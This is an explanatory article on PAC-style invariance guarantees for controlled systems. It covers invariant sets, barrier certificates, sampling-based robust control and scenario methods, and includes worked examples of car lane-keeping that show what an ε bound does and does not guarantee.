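# PAC-style invariance: bounding the probability that a controlled system reaches a failure state

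## What does it mean for a controlled system to stay safe?

PAC-style invariance is a safety guarantee for controlled systems such as cars, aircraft and robots. It puts an upper bound on the probability that the system reaches a state it must avoid. Engineers derive it from a finite number of samples when they cannot obtain a complete proof. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from machine learning theory. Invariance is an older idea from the study of differential equations. A set of states is invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves.

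Safety here means only that bad things do not happen, so a car that never leaves its parking space is safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this meaning to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs, which distinguishes safety from liveness, the requirement that good things eventually happen.

### A car in its lane

The state of a system is the list of numbers needed to predict what it will do next, given future outside influences. For a car keeping its lane, *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) uses four numbers: the car's distance from the centre of the road, its sideways velocity, its angle relative to the road (yaw), and the rate at which that angle changes. The controller is the rule that turns the current state into a steering command. The disturbance is any other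 outside influence on the state, such as a gust of wind, a rut, or the curvature of the road.

The states that the system must never enter form the failure set, and all the others form the safe set. In the lane-keeping example of *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025), the car's sideways displacement must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 and its sideways velocity between −8 and 8. In simulation, a controller built only to perform well let the car drift past these limits. The limit on one variable can also depend on another. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (2025) models the car as a rectangle that must fit between the lane boundaries, so the room left on each side depends on the car's angle.

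Time runs in steps. At step t the car is in state x(t), the controller reads that state and picks a steering angle, and a disturbance d(t) arrives. Once the controller is fixed, its rule can go into the equations of motion, and a single formula remains:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), d(t))

In this closed loop, the function f describes both the physics of the car and the behaviour of the controller. A starting state and a sequence of disturbances together determine a trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on.

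Closing the loop, so that the controller responds to the current state, matters a good deal for safety. Blanchini and Miani (2008), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, give the example of a warehouse where demand is between 1 and 3 units per period, production can reach 4, and the stock should end between 0 and 4. A manager who checks the stock each period and produces enough to bring it up to 4 will always have between 1 and 3 units left after delivery. A production schedule written in advance cannot guarantee this, because the uncertainty about total demand grows by 2 units per period and soon exceeds the width of the target range.

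### Sets that the system never leaves

A car sliding outwards at the edge of its lane is still in the safe set but is about to leave it. To know whether a system will stay safe, we have to check the states that follow its current one.

For a system without disturbances, a set Z is invariant if the next state f(x) lies in Z for every state x in Z, so a trajectory that starts in Z stays there forever. For a system with disturbances, Z is a robust invariant set if f(x, d) lies in Z for every x in Z and every disturbance d in a given range. If such a set lies inside the safe set, no trajectory that starts in it reaches the failure set, for any sequence of disturbances in that range. Control theorists often write "positively invariant", where "positively" means forwards in time. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys the literature on these sets and their uses in the analysis and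 design of control systems.

A classical recursion finds the largest such set. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, studied an early form with both control and disturbance, and Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, use the version without either. For the closed loop above, with safe set S, it reads:

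O₀ = S, and Oₖ₊₁ = the states x in Oₖ for which f(x, d) lies in Oₖ for every allowed d

Each pass deletes the states that can leave the current set in one step. Some of the remaining states can now leave the smaller set, so the next pass deletes those. After k passes, the remaining states are exactly the ones from which the system is sure to stay in S for k steps. If a pass deletes nothing, the recursion has finished, and the remaining states form the maximal invariant set, which contains every other invariant set inside S.

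A toy car illustrates the passes. The safe set contains offsets from −3 to 3, measured in half-metres from the centre line. The car also has a drift, a whole number of half-metres per step between −3 and 3, so there are 49 safe states. In each step the car moves sideways by its drift, and the controller then brings the drift one unit closer to zero. The table shows which offsets remain for each drift to the right; the results for drifts to the left are the mirror image.

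| Drift to the right | Safe set | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
| 1 | −3 to 3 | −3 to 2 | −3 to 2 | −3 to 2 |
| 2 | −3 to 3 | −3 to 1 | −3 to 0 | −3 to 0 |
| 3 | −3 to 3 | −3 to 0 | −3 to −2 | −3 only |

The first pass keeps the state with offset 1 and drift 2 because the car lands at offset 3, still in the lane. But the car now has drift 1, and the first pass has already deleted the state with offset 3 and drift 1, so the second pass deletes the original state too. A fourth pass changes nothing, and 29 of the 49 states remain. This result matches the car's stopping distance. A car with drift 3 slides 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units before it runs straight, which is the whole width of the lane, so it has to start at the edge it is drifting away from.

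If a gust can shift the toy car by one unit in either direction at every step, no state is left after four passes. The controller straightens the car but never steers it back to the centre, so four gusts in the same direction push even a perfectly centred car out of the lane. In the more realistic lane-keeping example of *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, the steering acts with a delay, and the invariant set also becomes empty if the controller has no preview of the road ahead.

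The recursion may also never stop. If the offset doubles at every step, each pass halves the set, and only the limit, the single point 0, is invariant. Wang and Jungers prove that finitely many passes are enough when f is continuous, the safe set is compact (closed and bounded), and the system settles to a rest point in the set's interior.

When the controller is still to be chosen, a state can pass the test for every finite number of steps even though no choice of actions keeps the system safe forever. Suppose the first action can be any whole number n, and the system then survives for exactly n steps. For any finite number of steps, some action keeps the system safe that long, but none works forever. Bertsekas showed that the limit of the recursion can differ from the true invariant set for this reason, and that a compactness condition removes the gap. This condition always holds when the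 sets of states and controls are finite, as they are on a digital computer, and the gap cannot arise at all when the controller is fixed.

### Barrier certificates

With 49 states, the recursion can be done by hand in minutes. With four continuous variables and nonlinear physics, the shape of the set can become very complicated, and Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, call the equations for the maximal robust invariant set generally intractable. A barrier certificate avoids the need to find the maximal set. It is a function B of the state that is positive on the failure set, zero or negative on the states where the system may start, and unable to go from zero or negative to positive as the system moves.

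Take a car whose only state is its offset y in metres. The controller removes half of the offset in each step, and a gust adds at most half a metre in either direction:

y(t+1) = y(t)/2 + d(t), with |d(t)| ≤ 0.5

The car fails if |y| exceeds 1.5, and it starts within 1 metre of the centre. The function B(y) = |y| − 1 is greater than 0.5 on the failure set and at most 0 on the starting states. The next offset is at most |y|/2 + 0.5 in size, so the next value of B is at most |y|/2 − 0.5, which is half of B(y). If B is zero or negative, it therefore stays so, and the car never gets more than 1 metre from the centre.

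Checking safety by simulation would mean running 1,048,576 gust sequences from each starting point to cover 20 steps, even if the gusts took only their two extreme values, and the result would not cover step 21. The single inequality covers every starting point, every sequence and every length of time. B = |y| − c works for any c from 1 to 1.5, and c = 1.5 certifies the whole lane. With c below 1 the check fails, because a gust can push the car out of the smaller set from its edge. A failed check means that the candidate function doesn't prove safety, but the car may still be safe.

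The idea goes back to a 1942 paper by Mitio Nagumo, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Nagumo worked in continuous time, where no trajectory leaves the set if the motion never points outwards at its boundary. As Ames and colleagues state the theorem, the function that describes the set must also have a nonzero gradient on the boundary. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie turned the idea into a method for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. They stressed that the method does not require computing the states the system can reach.

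In discrete time a single step can jump over the boundary, so the condition has to hold throughout the set, as it did for the car. *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cavorsi, Khajenejad and colleagues, 2020) proves that a suitable barrier function exists exactly when some choice of control can keep the system in the set. The difficulty is finding that function. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* also uses barrier functions to compute a weaker guarantee, an upper bound on the probability that a random trajectory reaches the failure set.

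### Probably approximately correct

The proofs above require knowing the function f and the full range of disturbances. Often an engineer has only a record of past gusts or a simulator to run many times. Learning theory studies what a finite sample can establish, and the standard answer comes from Valiant (1984), *A Theory of the Learnable*.

Valiant considered a learner that uses examples to produce a program for recognising a concept. The examples are drawn independently from an arbitrary, unknown probability distribution. The program may be wrong about some cases that were too rare to appear in the sample, or it may be badly wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. Valiant bounded both risks by showing that, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learner finds a program whose errors have a total probability of at most 1/h. He used the single parameter h for simplicity and noted that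 two independent parameters would be more precise. These are now written as ε and δ. "Approximately" refers to ε, the error that remains, and "probably" to 1 − δ, the chance that the sample was representative.

Valiant's illustration is an urn with a very large number of marbles of, say, ten colours. Nobody can rule out a single odd marble without emptying the urn. But by Valiant's formula, 2,921 draws are enough to ensure, with more than 99% probability, that any colours missing from the sample together make up less than 1% of the marbles. This holds whatever the size of the urn and the proportions of the colours, as long as the 1% refers to the same urn from which the sample came.

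For a controlled system, the marbles correspond to starting states, disturbances or whole trajectories, and the odd marble corresponds to a failure. *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2019) explicitly applied this reasoning to controlled systems, using what it calls PAC barrier certificates. The samples are drawn from a distribution called the reference distribution. The general claim is that, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, a closed-loop system that starts in the certified set has probability at most ε of entering the failure set within the stated horizon.

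In symbols, let F be the failure set, T the horizon (the number of steps for which safety is claimed), P the reference distribution and Pᴺ the distribution of N independent draws from it. Then, for starts in the certified set:

Pᴺ[ P( x(t) ∈ F for some t ≤ T ) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability concerns a future run of the system. The outer one concerns the samples, which determine the set the procedure certifies. An unlucky draw can yield a set from which the true risk is greater than ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 for a single trip and δ is one in a million. Then, barring a one-in-a-million unlucky draw, at most one trip in a hundred leaves the lane on average. Reducing δ further makes that limit more certain but doesn't lower it.

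Published guarantees of this form differ mainly in what the inner probability ranges over, so the same ε can mean quite different risks. Wu and colleagues give one of the stronger versions. They assume that f is known but the distribution of the disturbances is not, and they sample only disturbances. Their ε bounds the probability of leaving the safe set over an infinite horizon, and the bound holds separately for each starting state in the certified set. If their procedure finds no certificate, we can conclude nothing about the system.

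## Why replace the worst case with a probability?

A proof that a system avoids failure under every disturbance is stronger than a bound on the probability of failure, but engineers often can't get one. They may not know the equations of motion, the computation may take too long, or the worst disturbance may be so severe that no set of states satisfies the proof's conditions.

### Unknown equations

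For many machines, nobody has written down the function f. Engineers can try to reconstruct it from recorded behaviour, but Wang and Jungers point out that most classical methods handle only linear or simple nonlinear systems. The result can also contain considerable errors, so a set that is invariant for the reconstructed system may not be invariant for the real one.

The alternative is to work directly from observations of a black-box system, one that engineers can run but for which they have no equations. No finite number of observations can alone establish that every state in a set stays in it, because the system might behave differently from a state that nobody tried. A Lipschitz constant would make this possible by limiting how far apart two next states can be, given the distance between the current ones. But such constants are difficult to compute, according to Wu, Xue and colleagues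 (2025) in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*. They also consider invariance for every state of a black-box system often too restrictive or impractical to demand. It implies that the system stays safe forever, which is a very strong conclusion when researchers can reliably predict the system's behaviour for only a few steps.

### Computations that take too long

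Even when f is known, the exact answer may be infeasible to compute. Control theorists showed this in the early 1990s for robustness analysis, which asks whether a controller still works when the parameters of the machine differ from their nominal values.

Suppose a matrix governs how a linear system moves, and engineers know each entry only to within an interval. To guarantee that the system is stable, meaning that it returns to rest after a push, they must show that it is stable for every matrix in this range. Testing one matrix is easy, but they can't test them all. For a five-by-five matrix, a grid with ten values for each of the 25 entries has 10²⁵ points, and an unstable matrix could still lie between them.

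Vidyasagar and Blondel (2001), in *Probabilistic solutions to some NP-hard matrix problems*, list this question among several NP-hard problems in control theory. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems that researchers generally expect no algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

In *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994), Braatz, Young and colleagues proved a result of this kind for the structured singular value μ, a standard measure of robustness. A larger μ means that a smaller change can destabilise the system. They showed that a type of quadratic optimisation problem already known to be hard can be rewritten as a question about μ with less than four times as many parameters. A fast exact method for computing μ would therefore solve those optimisation problems quickly too. They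 concluded that exact methods for computing μ were probably futile for all but small problems.

Systems that switch between different rules of motion can be harder still. In *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997) studied systems as simple as two linear rules, one for each half of the state space. They showed that basic questions about the stability and controllability of these systems are either NP-hard or undecidable. An undecidable question is one that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. The safety question for hybrid systems, whether any trajectory reaches the failure set, is also undecidable in general.

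These theorems concern the hardest cases. Braatz and colleagues stressed that practical algorithms could still approximate μ well on typical problems. But a conservative approximation will sometimes fail to certify a safe system.

### A worst case that rules out every set

Conservatism can also come from the question itself, even when the equations are known and the computation is trivial. Take again the car whose controller halves its offset at every step, in a lane that ends 1.5 metres from the centre. With gusts of at most half a metre, the interval from −1 to 1 was invariant. Now suppose that a gust can reach a full metre:

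x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d(t), with |d(t)| ≤ 1

The interval from −r to r is robustly invariant only if a car at its edge stays inside after the largest gust. This requires 0.5r + 1 ≤ r, so r must be at least 2, but the lane ends at 1.5, so no such interval fits. No other set in the lane works either. The first pass of the recursion shrinks the safe set to the interval from −1 to 1, the second leaves only the centre, and the third leaves nothing. Three full gusts to the right move a centred car to offsets of 1, 1.5 and then 1.75, which is outside the lane.

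Under a worst-case analysis, therefore, no state is safe, and this would be true whether full gusts came at every other step or once in a century.

Suppose that the gust is at most half a metre on 99.99% of steps, independently from step to step. On each of those steps, a car in the interval from −1 to 1 stays in it. The probability that all of the first 1,000 steps are of this kind is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

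so a car that starts in the interval is safe for 1,000 steps with probability at least 90.5%.

This bound is conservative because it treats every large gust as a failure. A single large gust can take the car from the interval to an offset of at most 1.5, which is still in the lane. Small gusts can't push it out from there, so failure requires at least two large gusts. The probability of two or more in 1,000 steps is about 0.5%, so the car is safe with probability at least 99.5%. This tighter bound depends heavily on the gusts being independent, and a storm that brought large gusts in pairs would invalidate it.

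The example assumes the 99.99% is known. An engineer would have to estimate it from a record of gusts, which requires the confidence parameter δ.

### From exact analysis to random samples

Researchers had suggested random sampling for control problems by 1991, and the hardness results gave them a strong reason to pursue it. In *Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity*, Khargonekar and Tikku (1996) showed that accepting a high-confidence conclusion instead of a worst-case guarantee dramatically reduces the computation required. Khargonekar (1997) suggested in *Robust Control and Robust Identification*, a report to the project's funder, that this might start a trend towards a more "experimental" approach to robust control.

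Vidyasagar and Blondel's algorithm for the uncertain matrix draws matrices at random from the allowed range and tests each one for stability. If any is unstable, the answer is no, which is always right. If all are stable, the answer is yes, which may be wrong. After 459 stable draws, however, we can say with 99% confidence that at least 99% of the matrices are stable, as weighted by the distribution from which they were drawn. A larger matrix takes longer to test but needs no more draws, whereas the grid grows exponentially with the number of entries.

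*Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, 1997) gives explicit sample sizes for estimating the probability that a system reaches a given level of performance. Engineers can choose the accuracy and confidence first, then calculate how many simulations they need. The method also works when the uncertain parameters enter the equations in a complicated nonlinear way, because each simulation uses fixed values for them.

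The argument so far applies to a controller that is already finished. If engineers use the samples to choose the controller, the simple count is no longer valid, because with enough candidates, one may pass every sampled test by luck. Vidyasagar (2001), in *Randomized algorithms for robust controller synthesis using statistical learning theory*, used learning theory to address this problem and argued that, because of the hardness results, researchers must change what they mean by "solving" a problem.

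The main tool is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of sets is. It is the largest number of points for which the family can pick out every possible subset. In control design, each candidate controller defines the set of systems that it stabilises. If this family has a finite VC dimension, then with enough samples the observed success rates of all candidates are simultaneously close to their true rates, so the estimate also holds for the controller eventually chosen. Vidyasagar and Blondel used this result to look for a single controller that stabilises nearly all members of a family of systems, another problem whose exact form is NP-hard.

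The sample sizes were very large, though. For an accuracy of 0.01 and a VC dimension of 10, the formula that Vidyasagar and Blondel quote requires tens of millions of samples.

The scenario approach made robust design take much less computation for convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. A robust design has to satisfy one constraint for each possible value of the uncertain parameters, and there are usually infinitely many. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, kept only the constraints for randomly sampled values and solved the resulting finite problem. They bounded the proportion of the original constraints that the solution could violate, so a large class of difficult control problems could be solved in polynomial time in this weaker sense. Campi and Garatti (2007), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized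 Solutions of Robust Convex Programs*, found a bound that is exact for one class of problems and so cannot be improved without further assumptions.

*The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) gives an example of choosing two controller settings to suppress noise in a system with four uncertain coefficients. For the nominal coefficients, settings of −0.2 and −0.5 cancel the noise completely. Campi and colleagues sampled 5,206 sets of coefficients and found the settings that gave the lowest worst-case noise across them. These were −0.50 and −0.53, with a noise variance of at most 1.16. With a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, this limit holds for all but at most 1% of the possible coefficients. The new settings did slightly worse than the original ones on the nominal system, but the original ones exceeded the limit for some other sets of coefficients.

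### Sampling whole runs and invariant sets

Computer scientists were meanwhile using random runs to verify systems such as queues, whose state changes only at discrete events. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Simmons (2002) tested whether the probability of good behaviour within a time limit is above a required threshold. Their procedure simulates runs one at a time until there is enough evidence to accept or reject the property, and the user sets a separate limit on the probability of each error. The time limit ensures that each simulation ends.

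This method, now called statistical model checking, needs only sample runs from the system, so it could be used on systems for which no practical exact method existed. *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (2004) describes numerical methods as highly accurate but computationally intensive, and sampling as less accurate, with only probabilistic guarantees. The *Statistical Model Checking* page in the manual for PRISM, a verification program, recommends sampling for very large models on which the program's normal method is infeasible.

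A test of whole runs assesses the starting point or distribution that produced them, but it doesn't describe a region in which the system can safely operate. To find such a region, Wang and Jungers applied sampling to the invariant set itself in 2019, for systems without disturbances. Without knowing f, we can't tell whether a pass of the recursion deletes any states, but we can check whether it deletes any of the sampled ones.

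Wang and Jungers draw starting states at random from the safe set, run the system from each, and record when it first leaves the set. Suppose no sampled run first leaves at step k+1. If the starting states that first leave at that step had a large total probability, the sample would probably have included one. So the states that stay in the safe set for k steps probably form an almost-invariant set, meaning that the states that leave it in one step have a total probability of at most ε.

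A refined version continues until the last exit of any sampled run and needs fewer samples for the same guarantee. In practice, the user must judge when that last exit has happened, since a run that has stayed inside for a long time could still leave later. Wang and Jungers describe their work as the first to give rigorous probabilistic invariance guarantees for black-box nonlinear systems.

*Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, from the same year, uses PAC barrier certificates and samples only the starting states. It assumes that the equations are known and requires the conditions on the system's motion to hold exactly for every state and disturbance in the range. A system that starts where the certificate is zero or negative is therefore safe forever, and ε bounds the proportion of intended starting states outside this region.

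This relaxation produced certificates where the exact version of the same method had failed. For a pendulum with uncertain coefficients, the exact version found no certificate even with the state space and the starting region each divided into 10,000 boxes. The relaxed version needed only 400 boxes for the state space and 10,000 random starting states, and it found a certificate that covered all but 180 of those states. In an example with 101 state variables, the certificate covered every sampled starting state and took two and a half minutes to compute.

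In *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) went on to study continuous-time systems whose equations are unknown. They learn a simple model from observations, with a margin of error that probably contains the system's trajectories over a finite period.

### What the new guarantee tolerates

To get these gains, researchers replaced a proof that rules out every failure with a guarantee that allows a small set of failures and doesn't locate them. If up to 1% of the allowed matrices may be unstable, the unstable ones could be spread evenly across the range, or they could all lie in the corner towards which the machine drifts as its parts wear. An opponent who can choose the disturbance may also be able to find them.

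Sampling cannot detect some failures. Suppose we want to test whether every number between −1 and 1 is nonzero. Zero is a counterexample, but a number drawn uniformly at random has probability zero of being exactly zero, so the test will pass however many numbers we draw. Vidyasagar and Blondel met the same difficulty when they asked whether a range of matrices contains one with determinant zero. They instead asked whether the determinant always stays at least a chosen distance from zero. The matrices that violate this condition generally have a positive probability, so a large enough sample can reveal them.

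The tolerated set may also be empty. In a two-tank example from the 2019 work on PAC barrier certificates, the certificate covered all 10,000 sampled starting states. The samples alone could only bound the uncovered proportion at a fraction of a percent, but a separate exact solver confirmed that it was a true barrier certificate.

Designers control the size of the tolerated set, since they can make ε as small as they like by drawing more samples. But that size depends on the distribution used to measure it. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu asked which distribution is reasonable when engineers know only the range of each parameter, and defended the uniform distribution using two worst-case criteria. Campi and colleagues allow the probability to describe either how often each case occurs or only how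 much importance the designer attaches to it.

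## What does the ε bound say about a controlled system?

In a PAC guarantee, the confidence parameter δ covers the draw of the samples, and the risk level ε covers the system's later behaviour. An ε of 0.1% can refer to states, starting points, disturbances or the error of a model. In one of these senses, a system can meet the bound and still be certain to fail within 11 steps.

### What the confidence refers to

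Suppose engineers test a finished controller on 459 random trips and see no failure. As with the 459 stable matrices, they can state with 99% confidence that the controller fails on at most 1% of trips. The 99% describes the testing procedure, in which a controller that fails on more than 1% of trips has less than a 1% chance of passing. It is not the probability that this controller meets the limit, because the controller's true failure rate doesn't depend on the test and the claim is either true or false.

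To see the difference, imagine a workshop that tests 10,000 controllers, each of which fails on 1.1% of trips. The probability that one of them completes 459 trips without failure is

0.989⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0062

so about 62 controllers pass. All 62 certificates are false, although the confidence statement is correct, because false certificates result from only 0.62% of the tests. To work out how likely a certified controller is to meet the limit, the workshop would also need to know how many good controllers it received.

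The formal statements have the same structure. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, write their guarantees as

P( the procedure accepts ⇒ the safety bound holds ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the draw of the samples. In logic, an implication is true whenever its first part is false, so every draw that the procedure rejects counts towards the 1 − δ. A procedure that rejected everything would have a confidence of 100%.

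If ε bounds the probability that a run fails, then before sampling, the probability that the procedure will issue a certificate and the next run will fail is at most δ + ε.

A single δ must also cover every statistical step in the procedure. Wu and colleagues question an earlier method that used the same confidence parameter at several stages, because the probability of an error in at least one stage can then exceed that parameter. They also correct an earlier theorem that has one layer of probability over states and another over times. Its proof used the same time samples in both layers, which made the guarantee invalid. Their proof uses fresh samples for the inner layer.

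### What ε can be taken over

The simplest choice is to count the states that leave a set in one step. For a system without disturbances, Wang and Jungers call Z an ε almost-invariant set if

P( {x ∈ Z : f(x) ∉ Z} ) ≤ ε

where P is the uniform distribution on the whole safe set. The share ε is therefore relative to the safe set and not to Z, which makes the condition easy for small sets to satisfy. If Z fills a thousandth of the safe set, it is almost invariant with ε = 0.001 even if every state in it leaves immediately.

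The 2025 paper on convex computations by Wu and colleagues takes the size of the set into account. It concerns systems whose controller is still to be chosen, with a set U of possible control inputs. With high confidence, their PAC controlled invariant set satisfies

P( f(x, u) ∈ Z for some u ∈ U | x ∈ Z ) ≥ 1 − ε/P(Z)

The ε bound applies to the fraction of states in Z from which at least one control input keeps the system in Z for one more step. It doesn't identify which input does this.

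The correction can be large. For an oscillator without control inputs, an ε of 0.3 produced a set that filled 66.5% of the safe set, but the guarantee covered only 54.9% of the states in it. With an ε of 0.01, the set shrank to 53.5% of the safe set and the guarantee covered 98.1% of its states. Wu and colleagues simulated a million starting states for 500 steps and found that about 59.1% of the safe set stayed safe. At least 11% of the states in the larger set must therefore lead out of the safe set. The smaller set lay entirely within the region that stayed safe in the simulation.

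A second option is to count starting states by what happens on the whole trajectory. With S as the safe set, the condition becomes

P( {x ∈ Z : the trajectory from x leaves S at some time} ) ≤ ε

Now a starting state counts against the bound no matter how late it fails. Wang and Jungers' refined procedure also gives this kind of guarantee. If the last exit among the N sampled runs comes at step t*, the procedure keeps the states that stay in the safe set for t* steps. Suppose that more than a share ε of all starting states stay that long but leave later. The sample cannot have included any of these states, because the last exit would then have come after t*. A random sample would miss them all with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With 2,995 samples, these states make up at most 0.1% of the safe set, with 95% confidence.

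The value of t* depends on the sample drawn. In one of their examples, it ranged from 25 to 76 over 1,000 repetitions of the sampling.

If disturbances act on the system, ε can instead bound the risk from the next disturbance:

P_d( f(x, d) ∉ Z ) ≤ ε for every x ∈ Z

Here P_d is the distribution of the disturbances. From any state in Z, the next disturbance pushes the system out of Z with probability at most ε. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds of this form for systems with known equations, so its method needs to sample only the disturbances.

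When the equations are unknown too, researchers sample states and disturbances together. Suppose that a random state followed by a random disturbance leads out of the safe set with probability 1%. This could mean that every state carries a risk of 1%, or that 1% of the states fail every time and the rest never do. In their one-step paper, Wu and colleagues separate the two sources of risk by using two parameters:

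P( P_d( f(x, d) ∈ S ) ≥ 1 − ε₂ ) ≥ 1 − ε₁

If the combined probability of a violation is at most ε₁ε₂, then from at least a fraction 1 − ε₁ of the states, the system stays safe for one step with probability at least 1 − ε₂. Otherwise, more than a fraction ε₁ of the states would have a risk above ε₂, and the combined probability would exceed ε₁ε₂. To show that 99% of states are each 99% safe for one step, it is enough to bring the combined probability down to 0.01%.

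Finally, ε can be the error of a calculation. Engineers may learn a model from data, such as a Markov chain, and compute a failure probability p̂ on the model. The guarantee then has the form

|p̂ − p| ≤ ε

where p is the failure probability of the real system. If the model gives 3% and ε is 1%, the real system may fail up to 4% of the time. A small ε of this kind means that the calculation is accurate, and an accurate calculation can show that a system is dangerous.

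### When almost every state stays but every trajectory leaves

It is natural to expect that a system will rarely fail if only 0.1% of states leave a set in one step. But a simple example shows that it can fail every time. Let x be a car's distance from the kerb, as a fraction of the width of the road. A faulty controller halves this distance at every step, and the car hits the kerb once it is closer than a thousandth of the width:

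f(x) = x/2 for x ≥ 0.001, and the car leaves the set [0, 1] in the next step if x < 0.001

Under the uniform distribution, only 0.1% of the states leave in one step, so the whole road is an almost-invariant set with ε = 0.001. Yet every car hits the kerb within eleven steps. Even a car that starts at the far side, at x = 1, is at 1/1,024 after ten steps and hits the kerb on the eleventh.

| Step | Starting positions that leave at this step | Share of all starts | Share of the runs still on the road |
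|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.002 to 0.004 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.008 to 0.016 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.032 to 0.064 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.128 to 0.256 | 12.8% | 14.7% |
| 10 | 0.256 to 0.512 | 25.6% | 34.4% |
| 11 | 0.512 to 1 | 48.8% | 100% |

The strip next to the kerb is always 0.1% of the road, and the reference distribution assigns it negligible probability. But the dynamics carry every car towards the strip, so a car becomes more likely to be in it over time.

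A sampling procedure can certify this road without any statistical error. Suppose we apply the simpler procedure of Wang and Jungers, which stops at the first step in which no sampled run leaves, to 1,000 random starting positions. There is a 37% chance that none of them is in the strip, in which case the procedure returns the whole road. By their theorem, we can then state with more than 99.5% confidence that at most 1% of states leave in one step, which is true but doesn't help the driver. The refined procedure would return the empty set if at least one sampled position were above 0.512.

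The example matters because some researchers recommend reusing a one-step guarantee as the system runs. In their one-step paper, Wu and colleagues argue that the sampling distribution serves only to measure the volume of the safe region, so the guarantee holds however the actual distribution of states changes. They conclude that whenever the system is in the safe set, its current state is probably one from which the next step is safe. The convex-computation paper also recommends applying its guarantee recursively.

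The first part of this argument is correct, since the volume of the bad region doesn't change. But the conclusion follows only if the system's current state is distributed roughly like the samples. By the eleventh step on our road, every remaining car is in the bad 0.1%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories may be unsafe despite their guarantee, but the road example shows that all of them may be.

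### A distribution that the dynamics preserve

The one-step share is much more informative if the dynamics preserve the reference distribution. This means that if x(0) has distribution P, then so do x(1) and all later states. Dellnitz and Junge (1996), in *On the Approximation of Complicated Dynamical Behavior*, give the standard definition:

P(B) = P( f⁻¹(B) ) for every set B

where f⁻¹(B) contains the states that move into B in one step. Such a distribution is called an invariant measure.

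Let L be the set of states in Z that leave Z in one step, with P(L) ≤ ε. A system can only make its first exit from Z if it is in L one step earlier. Since the distribution stays the same, the probability of being in L is at most ε at every step. Adding up over H steps gives

P( the system starts in Z and leaves it within H steps ) ≤ Hε

For example, suppose a system moves one place clockwise at every step around a ring of 1,000 positions, and position 1,000 is the failure state. The uniform distribution is preserved because each position's probability moves to the next. Only position 999 leads to failure in one step, so ε is 0.1%, as in the road example. But after 11 steps, only the starts from positions 989 to 999 have failed, which is 1.1% of all positions, or exactly Hε.

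A more general bound covers the cases between the ring and the road. Suppose that at some step the system is at most c times as likely to be in any given region as it would be under the reference distribution. Then the probability of leaving at the next step is at most cε. On the ring, c is always 1, but on the road it doubles with every step because the cars crowd into half the space they occupied before. After ten steps c is 1,024, so cε is greater than 1 and the bound no longer limits the probability.

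Engineers can try to keep c small by sampling states from the system's long-run operation instead of uniformly from the safe set. Froyland, Junge and Koltai (2011), in *Estimating long term behavior of flows without trajectory integration*, consider almost-invariance under such a distribution particularly meaningful for studying typical behaviour. But if failure is final, the failure set gains probability whenever a run enters it, so the dynamics can't preserve a distribution under which failures occur. The argument works for systems that recover or restart, as the one on the ring does when it moves from position 1,000 back to position 1.

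### Almost-invariant sets before PAC guarantees

Wang and Jungers adapted their definition from Dellnitz and Junge, who were not studying safety. They wanted to find regions in which a chaotic system stays for a long time before moving elsewhere. Their measure for a region A is the share of its states that stay in one step:

ρ( f⁻¹(A) ∩ A ) / ρ(A)

where ρ can be any distribution that gives A a positive probability. A value near 1 means that A is almost invariant. For the road with the faulty controller and the uniform distribution, the value is 0.999.

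Almost-invariance describes a set over a limited period, so it does not guarantee that a system will stay in the set in the long run. A set's escape rate measures how fast the share of starting states that have never left it shrinks as the number of steps goes to infinity. Froyland and colleagues point out that almost-invariant sets need not have low escape rates, as simple counterexamples show. In the road example, no starting state remains in the set after 11 steps, so the escape rate is infinite.

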